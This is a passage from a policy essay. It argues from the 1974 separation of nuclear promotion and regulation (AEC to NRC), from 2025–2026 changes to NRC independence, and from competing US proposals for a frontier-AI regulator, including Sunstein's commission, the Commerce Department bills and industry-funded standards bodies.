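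A second October rule changed contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes three tracks, chosen by the complexity of the application, with most cases due to end in about a year. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the rule "preserves public participation" while making hearings more efficient. The rule does not change the standards for a license. Hearings will now begin soon after the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review, which should save months. But opponents may have to make their case before they have seen the staff's conclusions, and this could make it harder to expose internal doubts like those that came out in the emergency cooling hearings.

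In November the NRC narrowed the role of the ACRS, its committee of outside experts. Trump had ordered the agency to cut the committee to its statutory minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The rule ends mandatory review of license renewals and bars the committee from starting general safety studies without the commissioners' approval, according to Gayed's investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). It will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17.

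Nieh defended this change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), saying it would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most," and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. Part of this argument has independent support. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that favors advanced reactors, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that reviews of familiar water-cooled designs were too long and generally not useful. The committee's warnings about the Fermi reactor and Three Mile Island also came during reviews of new reactors, and the law still requires those reviews.

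License renewals appear to be the smaller part of the change, judging by the estimated savings. Gayed puts the saving at 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours for the 85 renewals expected. Cutting back the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research saves an estimated 73,100 hours. Outside experts will now examine less of this research, which Congress assigned to the NRC to make it independent of reactor developers.

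A deadline alone does not give a regulator a duty to promote nuclear power, because the regulator can meet an 18-month deadline by refusing the license. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute made a similar point about the orders as a whole in *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation* (Behr, 2025). He said they require the NRC to reconsider radiation standards but do not order it to change its safety threshold: "The orders do not undermine safety." Congress had also asked for some of the same reforms. Even *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), an essay that raises concerns about the order, traces several of the order's instructions to laws that both parties supported.

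The danger comes from combining short deadlines with unfamiliar designs and fewer experienced people. Many of the new reactors use sodium, helium or molten salt for cooling, and Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, told Behr that there was "no way to cut corners" in analyzing such features. A significant number of staff have since left the agency, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*. Reviewers who run out of time can reject the application or approve it with questions still open, as the AEC did with the Fermi permit and the NRC did with the second Three Mile Island reactor. Their choice will depend partly on what their superiors want.

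### The president and the commissioners

Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, had already weakened the NRC's independence in February 2025. It required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House budget office for review before issuing them. Most agencies had done this for decades, but the NRC had been exempt. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance says the reasons for the exemption included the specialized knowledge that nuclear rules require and the danger of rules shifting with "changing political winds." The new requirement also covered the rewritten rulebook, so the White House could review the revision it had ordered.

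In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." Even supporters of faster licensing objected. Utility Dive reported that Stein's institute had found from the NRC's voting records that a full commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members.

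The law gave Hanson for-cause protection. A year later, the Supreme Court undermined that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose commissioners had the same protection. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had allowed such protections. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

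The decision applied directly only to the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says similar for-cause rules at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing." DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose heads the president could now remove without cause. The Court made an exception that day only for the Federal Reserve. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concludes that the NRC is now a "normal" executive agency under direct presidential control. The for-cause rule is still in the statute, but an NRC commissioner who relied on it in court would probably lose.

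Former NRC chairs see this loss of independence as the central problem. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025), Stephen Burns, Allison Macfarlane and Meserve called the NRC's safety requirements a global "gold standard" and warned that the White House's actions threatened that record. Burns also signed a letter, quoted by Gardner in Reuters, warning that politics could come to outweigh public health and safety. The industry also has reason to worry, because people who suspect that a president ordered a reactor's approval may not accept it even if the decision was sound. Macfarlane told Behr that political interference would "crater" public confidence in nuclear power.

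One argument for presidential control is democratic accountability. Voters can hold a president responsible for both accidents and electricity shortages, while few could name an NRC commissioner. But the benefits of announcing new reactors are immediate, and a serious accident may happen long after the president who pressed for a quick approval has left office.

Presidential control does more than any other change at the NRC itself to bring back the AEC's conflict of interest. The AEC's developers and regulators answered to the same commissioners. The Department of Energy and the NRC now both answer to a president who has set a target for nuclear growth and can probably fire the leaders of either. The NRC is still better protected than the AEC's regulators were, since it has its own budget, research office and governing statute. A president could also use this power to make regulation stricter.

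### The Energy Department's return to safety review

The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's development work. Through its Reactor Pilot Program, it authorizes companies to build and run test reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC license. Guerra and Khlaaf quote the department's promise that designs it approves "can and will be fast tracked for future NRC licensing." The program aimed to have three reactors sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, 2026, so the officials judging the reactors' safety also had a target date for starting them.

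The Energy Department's judgment can then carry over into commercial licensing. A company tests its reactor under the department's authorization, then cites the department's analysis and the test results when it applies to the NRC. The NRC's reviewers have to decide how much of that work to check again. For designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested and that have operated safely, Executive Order 14300 tells the NRC to focus "solely" on risks arising from the new use, which would leave reviewers little to recheck. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* reports that an official of the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting group with staff at the NRC, went further and said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs approved by the Energy Department.

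The final rule that the NRC issued on October 22 is more careful. It lets applicants use an earlier authorization by the Energy Department or the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) as evidence that a design's safety features work, but they must show how the authorization satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC received 136 comments on its draft and clarified in response that applicants still had to meet every requirement, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues likewise conclude that neither the Energy Department's approval nor running a reactor successfully at one of its sites will be enough for a license.

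A good argument for using this evidence is that data from a working reactor are usually better than calculations. In 1956 the ACRS asked for results from a prototype before it would vouch for the Fermi reactor. But an agency that promotes reactors oversees the tests, and the AEC's regulators had a similar problem with emergency cooling research. The NRC can ask for more tests, which the AEC's regulators often could not do, but an 18-month deadline and commissioners whom the president can dismiss will make this harder.

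The dual mandate has already returned for the pilot reactors. The Department of Energy both promotes them and decides whether they are safe enough to run, and no separate regulator has to agree. The pilot program extends the department's supervision of its own facilities to private companies' reactors, which may later serve as models for commercial plants.

### Electricity for AI

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has become a justification for these changes. The opening paragraph of Executive Order 14300 supports their claim, naming AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. A companion order refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence," and another directs the Energy Department to provide sites for reactors that would power AI infrastructure. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in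 the nuclear firms that will supply them.

This evidence shows how the administration defended the changes, but it does not show that AI caused them. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act after years of frustration with the NRC's handling of advanced reactors, and Executive Order 14300 also cites blackouts in Europe and dependence on foreign rivals.

Their objection about timing is more damaging to the administration's case. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so faster licensing of new designs could do little to meet that demand on time. Existing plants can help sooner, and some closed ones are preparing to reopen. But the expected upgrades to operating reactors would add only 2.4 gigawatts between 2025 and 2032, according to Longstreth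 and colleagues.

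## The split as an argument about who should regulate AI

The argument from the 1974 split has four steps. Officials whose success depends on an industry's growth have an incentive to discount its risks. The AEC acted on that incentive, for example by letting its reactor developers control its safety research. Government bodies that promote AI have the same incentive. AI safety regulation therefore belongs in an agency that has no duty to promote AI.

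People who compare AI with nuclear power usually argue that AI companies should need the kind of license that reactor owners need. For example, a former safety lead at OpenAI said that releases of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for hazard levels modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites, and for government-style examiners inside AI companies. These arguments are about how strict the rules should be, while the separation argument is about who should write and enforce them. A government could accept one without the other, either by licensing AI models from inside a department that promotes AI, as the AEC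 did with reactors, or by setting up a separate agency that only collects reports.

### What AI researchers have taken from the NRC

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, and international bodies. Work on domestic safety regulation is newer and treats the NRC as a possible blueprint, often alongside regulators of other dangerous industries, such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

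They mostly draw lessons about how a regulator should work. They want it to have deep technical expertise, follow a system from development through deployment, and learn from reported incidents. Some would also require developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold before going ahead. Several authors call for a single external body to audit companies or respond to incidents. This would separate the regulator from the companies, but not necessarily from officials who want the companies to grow. Hatz's review presents the NRC as a model but does not discuss the AEC or its abolition, the history that explains why the NRC is a separate agency.

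Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failed policies can serve as warnings. The argument for separating promotion from regulation is one such warning. It assumes only that officials respond to similar incentives in similar ways, not that an AI model resembles a reactor. But several scholars in the review also caution that a single historical case cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and that applies here. The NRC did not become much stricter than the AEC until Three Mile Island, so this history is better evidence that combining the two roles weakens regulation than that separating them strengthens it.

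### Proposals for a separate agency

In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for an independent agency like the NRC to regulate AI. That September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a more detailed plan. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes a body of five members, including a chair, that could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models.

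Sunstein names the NRC as a precedent, but he wants the regulator to be independent to reduce political pressure on it, not to keep it away from promotional work. He also suggests that the commission should generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules, which would partly address Devanney's complaint about regulators responsible only for safety. But the commission would not be responsible for supplying the technology, as Devanney's preferred agency would be.

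ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes broader powers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, wanted Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Developers would need a license to train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and data centers and application makers would need their own licenses. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, with membership divided nearly equally between the parties. ControlAI prefers to separate the regulator from a department that promotes industry, but its plan doesn't require this. In a footnote, it accepts that Congress might leave the institute in Commerce or move it to Energy or Homeland Security.

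Congress meant to protect the NRC's commissioners from removal without cause, but none of these agencies could count on that protection. Sunstein thinks that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot make an AI commission independent, though he does not rule it out. He suggests that a president might publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Courts could not enforce the promise, but breaking it might hurt the president politically.

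### Three bills that use the Commerce Department

Congress is considering a different arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

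The Commerce Department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The department's main mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities." *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that this mission could conflict with CAISI's priority of ensuring safety. For that reason, some lawmakers have considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy, War or State.

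| Proposal | Where the regulator would sit | Who could dismiss its head | What else the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Independent agency like the NRC | Probably the president | No host department |
| Sunstein | Separate five-member commission | Probably the president, perhaps after promising not to without cause | No host department |
| ControlAI | Separate commission, though a department is acceptable | Probably the president | No host if separate |
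| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Commerce Department | Probably the commerce secretary or the president | Promotes economic growth and controls exports |

The Commerce bills would put promotion and regulation under the same leadership, as at the AEC. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce, who is responsible for the growth of American business, would also decide whether to block an American company's most valuable product.

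In the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, the conflict affects the safety test. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Outside assessors would apply this test, but a Commerce official would license them and write the rules for their work. Because the Commerce Department is responsible for economic growth, it has a reason to let the assessors estimate the benefits generously.

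That official, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, would have had little standing to resist. The July bill let the commerce secretary make the appointment alone, and the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that every other under secretary in the department needs Senate confirmation. According to the essay, the bill also gave the office no funding or special hiring authority. Trahan has since revised the bill.

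The sponsors of these bills tend to describe the conflict of interest as one inside the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That is a good reason to have a government regulator, but it does not settle which part of the government should regulate AI.

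Commerce has practical advantages. CAISI is already there, and Transformer says it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A new agency would have to recruit its staff while the technology was changing quickly. It would also have met opposition from the White House, which told Congress in its AI policy framework to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

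Moving the regulator to the Energy Department could make the conflict worse, because the department inherited the AEC's development work. Its national security expertise and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies still make it an attractive host. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the AI systems the bill covered, subject to Congress's approval.

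### What happened at Commerce in 2026

Commerce has not been as consistently lenient in 2026 as the AEC was. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties then asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions nevertheless amount to a licensing system.

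Transformer attributes the export decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the decision, but its results apparently had little effect. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

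The problem was political control, and a separate agency whose head the president could fire would be exposed to it too. The department does not seem to have played down risk to promote growth, since its most visible action was to restrict a leading American company. The case does resemble the AEC's in its treatment of experts, because officials withheld CAISI's findings, much as the AEC had tried to withhold its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor. A legal duty to publish assessments, like the one Congress imposed in 1957, might address that withholding more directly than moving the office.

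Britain offers some evidence that the host department matters less than advocates of separation suppose. Its AI Security Institute sits in a department that also promotes the technology industry. Yet Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which could explain much of the difference. It also cannot block a model, so it has not had to make the kind of decision that a promotional department would be most likely to interfere with.

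### Standards and auditors outside the government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the search for the right agency is futile because every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since *Slaughter*. On his account, the president will be able to fire the agency's head at will, whether Congress creates a cabinet department or an office that can block releases.

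He proposes that an outside body write a standard for AI developers and that independent auditors check each company against it. His model is accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it worked like a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a reformed board took over, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

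By this account, though, the club reformed because a government regulator had something to withhold. An AI standards body would need similar pressure to become independent of the companies, and in the United States that pressure would come from officials who answer to the president. Becoming independent might also take a long time, since the accountants needed 28 years. The government is already involved in the plan's auditing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

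Advocacy groups also object to leaving the standards to anyone but the government. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies." Their objection does not fully apply to Gadinis's reformed board, which would not be an AI company, but their demand for binding standards does show that his plan needs a way to make companies comply.

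His objection is strongest against proposals that promise independence from the president. It is weaker against the separation argument, because Congress can still create an agency with its own budget and experts and no programs to promote the industry's growth, even if the president can fire its head. Interference with such an agency could also be easier to see. Hanson's dismissal from the NRC caused a public dispute, whereas an instruction from a commerce secretary to an office inside the department could go unnoticed. Still, a president determined to speed up AI could pressure a separate agency too, and separation would do little more than make that politically riskier.

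### When the industry pays

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another alternative to a federal agency in July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and oversees them under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to deploy a model in the United States. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

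A body like this would have no official duty to promote AI, but it could depend on AI companies for money. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings, where the company selling a bond pays the agency that rates it. That arrangement lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against industry capture by requiring more public governors than industry ones, though the public governors may also have conflicts of interest. The article recommends funding safety standards entirely from outside the industry and using company money for shared testing equipment.

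The NRC charges the companies it regulates, and both ControlAI and, more tentatively, Sunstein suggest charging AI companies. Industry funding is risky mainly when a company can choose its examiner or threaten to stop paying. By that measure, the FRONTIER Act is closer to the credit-rating system than a fee-funded NRC is. Its July version required the largest developers to hire their own assessors from a licensed pool, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness could lose clients. To limit this danger, the bill included rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's auditors on the assessors' independence. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having government evaluators do the testing, but they would work for a department that promotes growth.

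### Other lessons from the same history

Some people conclude from nuclear regulation that AI should avoid anything like it. Blake Scholl, founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objects that the NRC blocked nuclear power, which oversimplifies the history of the 1970s because utilities were already retreating before the NRC opened. Devanney's worry about an overcautious regulator is easier to defend. It could matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power in 1975, because AI companies are racing to release new models and a slow regulator would more clearly be the cause of a delay. But his worry is mainly an objection to requiring approval, and it would also apply to a slow licensing office inside Commerce.

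Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, take the opposite view of the earlier period. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), they present the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model for AI. They say the framework it created helped the United States lead in nuclear technology safely, and they praise its centralized federal oversight, originally under "a single Federal regulator," the AEC. They argue that the country needs clear rules that encourage commercial development because it faces China as a rival.

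The 1954 Act is an awkward model because it made the same agency promote and regulate nuclear power. Its licensing provisions have lasted, which supports the case for clear federal rules. But the NRC is also a single federal regulator for civilian reactors, which shows that a country can centralize its rules without asking the agency that enforces them to promote the industry.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

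The biggest difference is that the AEC owned laboratories and developed reactors itself, so its officials could lose programs and budgets if a design proved unsafe. Private companies build frontier AI, a contrast with early state control of nuclear technology that Hatz finds throughout the literature. The government promotes their work and buys some of it. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. A commerce secretary may want American AI companies to succeed, but has less at stake in any one model than the AEC's reactor division had in its breeder program. The incentive to be lenient is therefore probably weaker at Commerce than it was at the AEC, although pressure from the companies may partly offset this.

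Private ownership also changes what separation can achieve. In 1974 Congress could give the regulators a research office to make them less dependent on the AEC's developers. An AI regulator depends on the companies. They decide what outside evaluators may see, one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would change neither. A legal right to inspect models would help more, and the SAFE AI Act would come close to providing one by placing evaluators inside the companies.

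Congress would also have much less to separate today. In 1974 it could turn an existing regulatory division into a new agency with a budget of about $140 million a year. CAISI has about $15 million this year, about a tenth as much even before adjusting for inflation, and no legal power over the companies it tests. Creating an independent AI regulator would mean building most of it from scratch.

Reactor hazards were also easier to measure than those of AI, though imperfectly understood. When the AEC's critics attacked its emergency cooling rules, they could argue about a temperature limit and the experiments designed to test it. For AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment." Models become too capable for the tests, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a system can change after it is certified.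 This makes reactor-style licensing harder to copy, because a regulator needs a defensible threshold for refusing a license. Officials also have more room to interpret unclear results as their superiors would prefer, so it is more important that those superiors are not responsible for the industry's growth.
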